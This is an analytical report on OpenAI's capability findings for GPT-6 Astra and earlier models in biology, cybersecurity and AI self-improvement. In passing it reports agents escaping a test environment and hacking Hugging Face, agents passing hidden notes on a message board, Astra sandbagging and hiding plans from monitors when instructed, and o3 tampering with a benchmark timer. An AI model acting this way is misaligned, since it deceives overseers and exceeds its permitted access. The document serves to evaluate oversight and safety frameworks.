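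The result is weak evidence against High for the models of mid-2025, because only nine of the 153 participants completed the workflow. If 6% of novices succeed unaided, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. The framework's novice, who has some technical background, might also benefit more from a model's advice than participants who struggled with the basics.

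The trial couldn't justify removing the High designation, even for the models it tested, unless OpenAI decided that a 2.6-fold uplift was not meaningful. OpenAI hasn't defined "meaningful" numerically. Showing that a model is below High requires ruling out an important benefit, which takes more participants than detecting a large one. A trial of this size is therefore better suited to showing that a model is High than that it isn't.

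The result is even harder to apply to Astra, which came out more than a year later. An old trial can clear a new model only if other evidence shows that the new model isn't much better at the relevant skills. OpenAI's automated tests are supposed to supply that evidence, but two of the four may no longer be able to. Running a new trial for each model isn't practical either, because OpenAI was still releasing models as often as in 2025. Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and this trial took eight weeks to run.

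OpenAI lists its own "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among the evidence it considers for the High threshold, but the biology section of the Astra card contains no results from them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the studies support or undermine the precaution. Publishing even the number of participants and the success rates would show how close OpenAI is to determining whether the model reaches the threshold.

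### Four tests for Critical

The Critical threshold in biology concerns new threats, not known ones. OpenAI believes that two of the main obstacles to reaching it are coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Its tests for Critical all address design, and they use harmless or already completed experiments as substitutes for dangerous ones:

| Test | What the model predicts | What the skill stands in for | Threshold | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
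|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | Which altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly | Engineering viral carriers with less trial and error | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its activity | Knowing what a change to a protein will do before making it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well proteins from existing bat coronaviruses work with cell receptors from various mammals | Reasoning about how a virus and its host interact | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
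| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria and in the DNA it evolves alongside | Anticipating how a virus adapts to its host's defences | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 | Not given here |

The scores are on different scales. On the AAV test, a score of 1 means the model ranked every variant in the right order. On the SHP2 test, it means the model's predictions explained all the variation in the measurements. The phage score measures how improbable the model rated the mutations that actually occurred. If it is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at the threshold would have given those mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did.

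OpenAI introduced the last three tests with Astra, using unpublished data so the model couldn't look up the answers. It also ran those tests on a new helpful-only version of the model, which did worse than ordinary Astra on SHP2 and slightly better on the other two. All the scores fell short, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical.

The new tests replaced two older ones that had turned out to measure the wrong thing. In the first older test, the model had to work out which of five very similar candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one would. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some versions of the model from partway through training had learned this from an environment variable, a named setting that software can read, whose name included "single_true".

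If a model has to name exactly the right candidate, knowing from the leak that there is only one lets it score 20% by guessing. OpenAI's threshold for the test was 30%. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra did worse than it would have by picking one protein at random each time, perhaps because it kept choosing several candidates or none. Its score is therefore very weak evidence of how well it understands proteins.

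In the second retired test, Astra designed DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins, and OpenAI compared them with the output of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 11% of the comparisons, against a threshold of 90%. The test was flawed because another AI model judged the binding strength and nobody checked its judgments in a laboratory. A better score might have meant only that Astra had learned to reproduce the judge's mistakes. OpenAI reported both results one last time, so readers can see that changing the tests did not affect the verdict.

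### How much the "not Critical" finding can rest on

The Critical thresholds have weaker support than the High ones because they aren't based on people's results on the tests. OpenAI describes three of the four as difficult to set. It based those three on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the phage test it also relied on a statistical baseline that used data from other runs of the experiment. It based the fourth, for AAV, on advice from internal and external experts. All four are preliminary, and OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

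The finding depends more on the AAV threshold than on the SHP2 or coronavirus thresholds. The SHP2 threshold would have to be a third lower for Astra to reach it, and the coronavirus threshold 40% lower, so Astra would have stayed below both even if the experts had been quite badly wrong. Lowering the AAV threshold by only 12% would have put both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol above it. A simple open-weight protein model scores 0.288 on the AAV test, so Astra had covered about three-quarters of the distance from that score to the threshold.

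OpenAI could make these thresholds more informative by publishing the spread of the experts' answers. The finding is fairly safe if 13 of the 14 would have worried only at a score far above Astra's, but not if four of them would already have worried at 0.40 on SHP2. The single figure in the card is compatible with either case.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how much a model with a given score would help an expert make something new. OpenAI argues that its tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably can't do the real task. For SHP2, it points out that the model already has results for about half of the mutations and only has to predict the rest. This is a reasonable way to rule out a model that could design a pathogen by itself. But the Critical threshold also covers experts who use a model alongside specialist software and their own judgment.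 A model could help them by combining scattered findings or running that software well, without being good at any of the four predictions.

SecureBio's tests of longer tasks show some sign of this. In one, an AI agent rebuilds published biological AI models from the papers that describe them. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of getting past the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, Astra scored barely higher than Sol, but it gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit. SecureBio's experts doubted that answer would be efficient and reliable enough to work in practice. These tasks have no Critical threshold, so there was no fixed rule for how their results should count in the decision.

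OpenAI's later work shows that a low score can be misleading. Anyone who took Astra's 0.0% on the retired binding test as a measure of whether GPT-6 models could design a working binder would have been wrong. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, less than three months after reporting that score, presents laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins designed by its GPT-6 models. The tasks differ, since the retired test involved choosing between near-identical proteins instead of designing one. A protein that binds to a target is also very far from a new pathogen.

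Low scores are also much weaker evidence if a model can underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without OpenAI's monitors noticing when testers pushed it to, though the company stresses that its evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Adjusting for refusals doesn't help, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. This matters much more for the Critical judgment than for the High one, since OpenAI treats Astra as High anyway but relies on low scores to conclude that it isn't Critical.

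OpenAI's finding that Astra is not Critical in biology is probably still right. Astra fell well short on three of the four tests, and on two of the four it showed no statistically significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. But these results support only the conclusion that Astra is unlikely to be Critical, and OpenAI ruled it out entirely.

### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. The wording was firmer than before, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results on the High tests had fallen slightly, with a little progress on the Critical ones. He worried that the new model might be recognising tests and holding back, since it showed more signs of awareness that it was being evaluated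 than GPT-6 Astra had. He doubted that it was Critical in biology but wasn't confident.

SecureBio also found no clear jump in capability. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both virology tests, about three points above GPT-6 Astra, but lower on molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. On the DNA-screening test, the helpful-only version scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%.

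SecureBio's most important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the first version it received refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test. Earlier models had refused all of them in the same setting. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and by 6 November it had an updated version, with the same underlying model, that refused every request. OpenAI can therefore raise a refusal rate from almost nothing to 100% within a week, which is a strong reason not to interpret a raw biology score without knowing how often the model refused.

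OpenAI also changed which tests it used. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-sciences model, no longer included the tacit knowledge test but still included TroubleshootingBench and the four design tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added a group of assessments that it labels informational, separate from those it uses to judge High and Critical.

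Some of the new work covers parts of the Critical definition that the design tests miss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project, equivalent to several weeks of work on harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone. This is relevant to whether a model could complete the full engineering process without human help, as a Critical model could, but OpenAI has no indicative threshold for it yet.

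OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a helpful-only version would come up with ideas for new threats. They judged it weak at this because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. This is more direct evidence about the model's ability to generate ideas than any score on the design tests. But the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge would, while the Critical threshold concerns what a model could do for an expert. Having them use all their expertise would have tested that threshold more closely.

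## GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity: the first Critical finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, it said it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had never before placed a model at Critical in any category. In July, it had judged Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be below that level in cybersecurity.

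OpenAI based its August announcement on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and published no scores with it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

OpenAI was already tightening its security because of the Hugging Face hack when the doubts about Astra arose. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Some of the precautions the company took in August addressed both problems.

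### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's headline result on 1 September was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench. This public test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting.

The scoring is lenient, however, because the model gets five attempts at each flaw and one complete success earns full credit. If all the flaws were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 56% of its attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score. The result is good evidence that Astra can exploit flaws of this kind, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably.

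OpenAI also suspected that the score was too high because Astra had learned about old V8 flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The new set largely deals with the memorization problem, but it is small and still covers only V8.

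The most important evidence came from two long experiments on a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well defended. Astra got a goal, the source code, common research tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 helper agents at once. In security research with AI, a specialist usually steers the model towards promising areas and away from dead ends, but here OpenAI's experts could only supervise for safety and check the results.

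Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, using flaws it had discovered itself. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's September post says Astra combined several flaws to do this, but the system card says it found several and needed only one.

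The card also reports results that get less attention in OpenAI's posts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. The programs were privately written, so Astra couldn't have seen them. On Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 targets modelled on components of OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

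Irregular, the security company that had tested earlier OpenAI models, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

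### How the evidence fits the definition

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or carry out new attack strategies given only a high-level goal.

| Evidence | Result | Condition it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Part of the first: building attacks | The flaws were already public |
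| 20 recent V8 flaws | Far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol; two unknown flaws found along the way | Part of the first | Only one piece of software |
| Expert-supervised browser and operating system work | Full compromise of both | The first, most directly | Only two targets |
| SRE-Bench | 99.2%, against 68.7% for Sol | A skill useful for both | No attack on a live system |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22, against 1 for Sol | Part of the first | Single components, not whole systems |
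| Irregular's real-product challenges | 86 of 226, against 34 for Sol | The first, for a wider range of systems | No success on fully hardened targets |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 solved at least once, against 6 for Sol | The second | Average success of 59%, in a closed test environment |

OpenAI has not said which condition Astra met. It describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This follows the first condition but is slightly looser than the definition, which requires no human intervention. In the browser experiment, people intervened once, to tell Astra that its first success didn't count. That seems too minor to change the finding, since an attacker would have learned the same thing by trying the attack on the public version.

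The weak point in the finding is the word "many." OpenAI's own experiments covered two well-defended targets. Irregular tested far more, but had no success on the best-defended ones. The results may differ partly because OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of helpers, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the stronger result, since test results are only lower bounds on what a model can do. But two successes establish "many" only if one assumes that a model able to break a leading browser and an operating system could also break most other things. That assumption is reasonable, because those are among the most heavily defended programs in wide use.

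Evidence for the second condition is much thinner. Carrying out a new attack strategy against a defended organisation means choosing a route, adapting as defenders respond, and avoiding detection. No test in the card involved live defenders. Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's short detection-evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex in February. If OpenAI had relied on this condition alone, "cannot rule out" would still have been the accurate phrase in September.

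OpenAI's finding was sound on the first condition, but the company reached it by judgment, not by applying a fixed rule. For High, it had announced three tests that a model had to pass. For Critical, it retired two of them, the hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, because its models had become too good at them, and it published no pass marks for the tests that replaced them. OpenAI may well have set pass marks internally, but outsiders can't tell which tests Astra would have had to fail to stay at High.

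### Doubt at Critical and doubt at High

When OpenAI was unsure whether ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex were High, it announced the precautionary label on each model's launch day. With Astra, it acted on its doubt about Critical before launch. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was restricting Astra's network and tool access, isolating its test environments, and strengthening protection of its weights. It paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new controls and began monitoring every use in which the model acts through tools. It also said it would bring in government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI took these steps more than three weeks before it found that Astra was Critical.

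The framework supports this difference, because a Critical model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, or a thief could steal it, before its release.

Doubt about whether Astra was Critical also gave OpenAI a stronger reason to study the question. As in the GPT-5 calculation, a study that might clear a model is worth more when the safeguards are a bigger burden. Astra's safeguards left computing clusters idle, delayed training, and required monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a study that cleared the model would have saved a lot of money.

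The evidence pointed the other way, but the finding had little consequence for OpenAI. The framework lets the company resume work once it has adequate safeguards, whatever the model can do. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The public had known for 25 days that the model might be Critical, but did not learn of the finding until OpenAI had cleared the model for release.

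### The order to halt development

For a model that is Critical in cybersecurity, the table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework contains an unusually blunt instruction. Until the company has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". OpenAI did not halt everything. These are the steps it has described:

| Period | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued |
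|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July hack | Research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some runs, once OpenAI had cleared them one by one under new controls |
| Two weeks after the hack | Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Other research |
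| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra and cyber workloads | Smaller-scale training and testing; work on products |
| From 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted |

OpenAI's September post ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face hack rather than to Astra's test results, while its August post attributes the wider slowdown to both. Forlini reported that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The doubt about Astra clearly led to the pause on work that fell short of the new controls and the extra monitoring.

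Forlini described the framework as having committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. Whether OpenAI kept that commitment depends on when the duty began. Astra was formally Critical only from 1 September, and by then OpenAI had described protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. If the duty began on that date, OpenAI didn't have to pause. But a duty that begins only when the company announces its conclusion would let it keep training a dangerous model until it decides. If the duty begins when the model has the capability, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra in early August, but it continued smaller-scale training.

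There is a sensible argument for continuing some of that work, since OpenAI couldn't have learned whether Astra was Critical, or whether its safeguards held, without running the model. According to OpenAI's account of 18 August, the smaller runs served to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This argument is stronger for the evaluations than for the training, though OpenAI needed some training to improve the model's alignment.

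The word "specified" is also ambiguous. The instruction is to specify standards, which a company can do quickly, but a separate provision requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The framework's appendix describes adequate safeguards only for High, so it contains no Critical standard for judging what OpenAI did in August.

OpenAI published fairly concrete requirements on 18 August. Any program written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox, and breaking one component should not be enough to reach the internet. Automated detectors examine all text the model generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI alone decided that these requirements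 were strict enough for Critical.

OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the instruction but not its strictest reading. It slowed down at some expense and restarted the largest run only after tightening its controls. But it did so four days before telling the public that Astra was Critical, so nobody outside the company could object in time.

### What critics made of it

Some commentators had expected the Critical level to restrict development much more strictly. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 text, described it as the point at which a developer should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".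 The Astra case supports this objection, because OpenAI could satisfy the text by believing that its protections were sufficient, and it used the word "believe".

Other criticism concerned the company's competence. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching the logs of AI agents is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had missed a message board on which its agents had been leaving each other notes for months. The company replied that it had always monitored its riskiest work closely and was now widening the coverage. As Forlini pointed out, OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the hack when it announced its new rules, which made it difficult to judge whether the rules were adequate.

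OpenAI presented the slowdown as evidence that a developer can pace itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own pledge to pause, made the strongest case against a unilateral halt. In a passage of its safety policy quoted by Axios, it warned that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. OpenAI's framework makes no exception to the halt for when rivals continue, although it does allow the company to loosen safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

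Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the episode a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed. In Washington, lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Representative Lieu's website.

### Releasing a Critical model

The default version of Astra, which is the one most people can use, refuses most of the work that led to its Critical rating. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests to build an attack demonstrating a flaw. With access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for security teams, Astra completed 92%. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of more advanced cyber work. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged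 that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra misbehaving without a malicious user. It had argued that its framework didn't require safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it applied them to Astra both inside the company and in its products. These safeguards include an alignment test that the model must pass before staff can use it.

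The main evidence that Astra would not repeat the July hack came from a test based on it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running when they attacked Hugging Face, and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a more capable model might also be better at recognising bait. OpenAI also said its production safeguards would have prevented the hack, but this is less reassuring at the Critical level than it sounds, because the company had switched them off for testing. Testers usually have to do this to measure a model's capabilities, so the danger during development is greatest when product safeguards are absent.

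The monitoring also has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the visible reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes sabotage tasks without the internal monitors detecting it. The framework requires the safety case for a High or Critical model to be robust to any such ability that testers discover. OpenAI argues that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break rules and that isolation limits the damage if it does.

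The monitors in OpenAI's products also have gaps. OpenAI doesn't run the misalignment monitor in one of its older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer interface, OpenAI can't link separate steps or stop the task automatically. The company judged the remaining risk acceptable and acknowledged that harmful actions could occur before a monitor intervenes.

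### The rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It then made the Critical finding, and cleared the model for release, under the old text. This isn't a clear breach, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, not that it would. But the update was supposed to settle what a Critical standard is, and that was still missing in August.

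OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December 2026. In September it was still quoting the 2025 definition of Critical, and in November it was still rating models on the same scale. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May, isn't the new version, because it predates the announcement. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes its protections from research to public release and is the closest thing to an outline of what the new version might cover.

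The delay lets OpenAI take account of what it learned from Astra, but it also means the company will be writing the rules for Critical models after building and selling one. A new text could replace the order to halt with something closer to what OpenAI did, which was to keep working under tighter controls. That might be a better rule, since the present one is unclear about what must stop and when. However, it would also remove the framework's only explicit instruction to stop.

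### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits set by researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's own figures, which the article repeats, GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 of the 1,724 known Linux flaws that it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity.

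These results, particularly the previously unknown Firefox flaws, strengthen the case that the model meets the first condition of the Critical definition. They are weaker evidence of how many well-defended systems the model can break into, because the Linux flaws were already known and the Firefox work produced evidence of flaws and repeatable tests for them, not finished attacks.

GPT-6 Cyber also relies on a different kind of protection from Astra's. OpenAI initially offered it only to a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). The framework allows trusted access as an argument for safety, but that argument fails if an attacker steals an approved customer's account or an approved customer goes beyond the agreed work, both of which OpenAI lists among the risks it plans for.

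GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Under the Critical definition, a successor stays Critical if it keeps its predecessor's hacking ability. OpenAI would therefore have to protect GPT-6.2 Astra during development as it protected GPT-6 Astra, unless tests showed a marked loss of that ability. The framework still doesn't define the standard for this protection.

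## AI self-improvement: repeated findings of "not High"

From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI judged its models below High in AI self-improvement, even after it had begun treating them as High in biology and cybersecurity. It also made no precautionary designation in this category. This was the longest run of "not High" findings under the 2025 framework, and it ended in November 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High.

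### An effect inside one company

A model reaches High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with their 2024 baseline. Research engineers write the code for experiments, run them and work out why they failed.

The biological and cybersecurity thresholds concern what someone could do with a model, which testers can at least imitate with novices in a laboratory or with a simulated network. The self-improvement threshold concerns how much more OpenAI's researchers get done with the model, which also depends on what else slows them down.

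Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on engineering and four spent waiting for training runs. An assistant who takes on half of the engineering shortens the project to seven weeks. A model that did all the engineering instantly would shorten it to four weeks, and better engineering could not shorten it further. A company with more chips per researcher would wait less and gain more from the same model. Whether a model reaches High in this category therefore depends partly on the company using it, so testing the model alone cannot fully establish it.

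The 2024 baseline is also hard to apply. If OpenAI compares a new model only with the previous one, it misses the help its researchers have gained from earlier models since 2024, and each year fewer of them will remember how long their work took without that help.

OpenAI has an advantage in testing for AI self-improvement that it lacks in biology, because the people the model would help are its own staff. It could give a new model to some teams a month before others and compare how long similar projects take. The result would be rough, but it would address the threshold directly. For both o3 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead published tests of a model working alone on set tasks.

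### o3 and GPT-5: well short

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI used five tests, ranging from interview questions to the reproduction of whole research papers:

| Test | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interviews | Answer 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on OpenAI's own interviews | Nearly perfect on the coding problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software, 477 tasks | 71% (helpful-only o3) |
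| SWE-Lancer | Do software jobs for which clients had paid freelancers | 55% of the coding jobs (helpful-only o3 with web access) |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, checked by hidden tests | 44% (o3) |
| PaperBench | Rebuild 20 published AI papers from scratch | 24% (o4-mini) |

OpenAI did not publish an indicative threshold for any of these evaluations. It reasoned that the models did well on clearly specified coding but poorly on realistic or open-ended work, which suggested that they lacked the abilities needed for High. The scores fit this reading, since they generally fall as the tasks get closer to research. An engineer who could reproduce fewer than half of their colleagues' changes would not be a strong mid-career hire, though the comparison is imperfect because a human engineer could have asked the colleague what the change was for.

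The PaperBench results are less reliable than the others. o3 scored 18%, below both o4-mini and the older o1, which got 23%. It seems unlikely that o3 was really worse at research than o1, so OpenAI may not have drawn out its full ability.

METR tested early versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. It estimated their time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time, at about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts. In a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that its program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR counted runs that succeeded by cheating as failures. OpenAI gave METR some of its internal test results and background to help interpret them.

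OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 45% on its test of code changes made by staff, one percentage point above o3. GPT-5 scored 2% on a new test of 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI again found that the model was below High.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a plausible range from 65 minutes to almost four and a half hours. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it built the model. This mattered because METR had found no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs but had warned that outputs might not reveal it. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

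METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, but it set the threshold for that risk at making researchers more than ten times as productive. OpenAI's High threshold is much lower. It is equivalent to giving every researcher an extra mid-career engineer, which would be a large gain but far less than a tenfold one. METR's conclusion is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding but doesn't confirm it. GPT-5's time horizon is better support, because it is much shorter than the weeks-long projects a mid-career engineer handles.

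### GPT-6 Astra: just short of an unpublished mark

By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced most of these tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a set that it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol in July:

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find the cause of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days | Share of bugs resolved |
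| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a raw open-source model into one that does well on a chosen benchmark, within five hours | 0 for matching the raw model, 1 for matching its developer's finished version |
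| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems based on machine-learning competitions | Rank against a pool of strong solutions |

Astra did well at writing low-level programs and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of shortening training time. The best human result on that test cuts the time by 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI pointed out that improving a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a very large one.

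The debugging score was the only result that OpenAI compared in words with a High threshold. Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs (78.05%), which OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold without publishing the number. Astra missed by one bug if the threshold was 80%, and by five if it was 90%. With so few tasks, chance alone could move the score by about six points in either direction, so it could more easily explain a one-bug miss than a five-bug miss.

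OpenAI explained that Astra still solved only a subset of the difficult bugs. This is weaker than the reason it gave for o3. The test includes only bugs that somebody at OpenAI eventually resolved, so OpenAI's researchers as a group score 100% by construction. A single engineer would be unlikely to match that, and the threshold is set at one engineer per researcher. Testing how many of the 41 bugs a good mid-career engineer could fix alone would have provided the missing comparison.

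OpenAI later dropped its project-delay test because a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. GPT-5's 2% score on that test therefore understated how close it was to High, though presumably not by enough to change the finding, since it did no better than o3 on the other tests based on OpenAI's internal work.

OpenAI reached the same conclusion in September about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were slightly worse at debugging than their predecessors. Its notes on those models describe Astra's debugging score as below the "Critical threshold", but the main text describes it as below the threshold for High. This is probably a mistake, but readers can't check because OpenAI didn't publish a number.

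### What OpenAI reports about its own research

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

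Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's measurements, the share of two- to four-hour tasks its agents finish without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. It also reports that OpenAI credits Codex, its coding agent, with contributing to insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of progress in pretraining and proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text the model has not seen, OpenAI takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score is:

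−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a model scoring 0.76 gives it about 47%.

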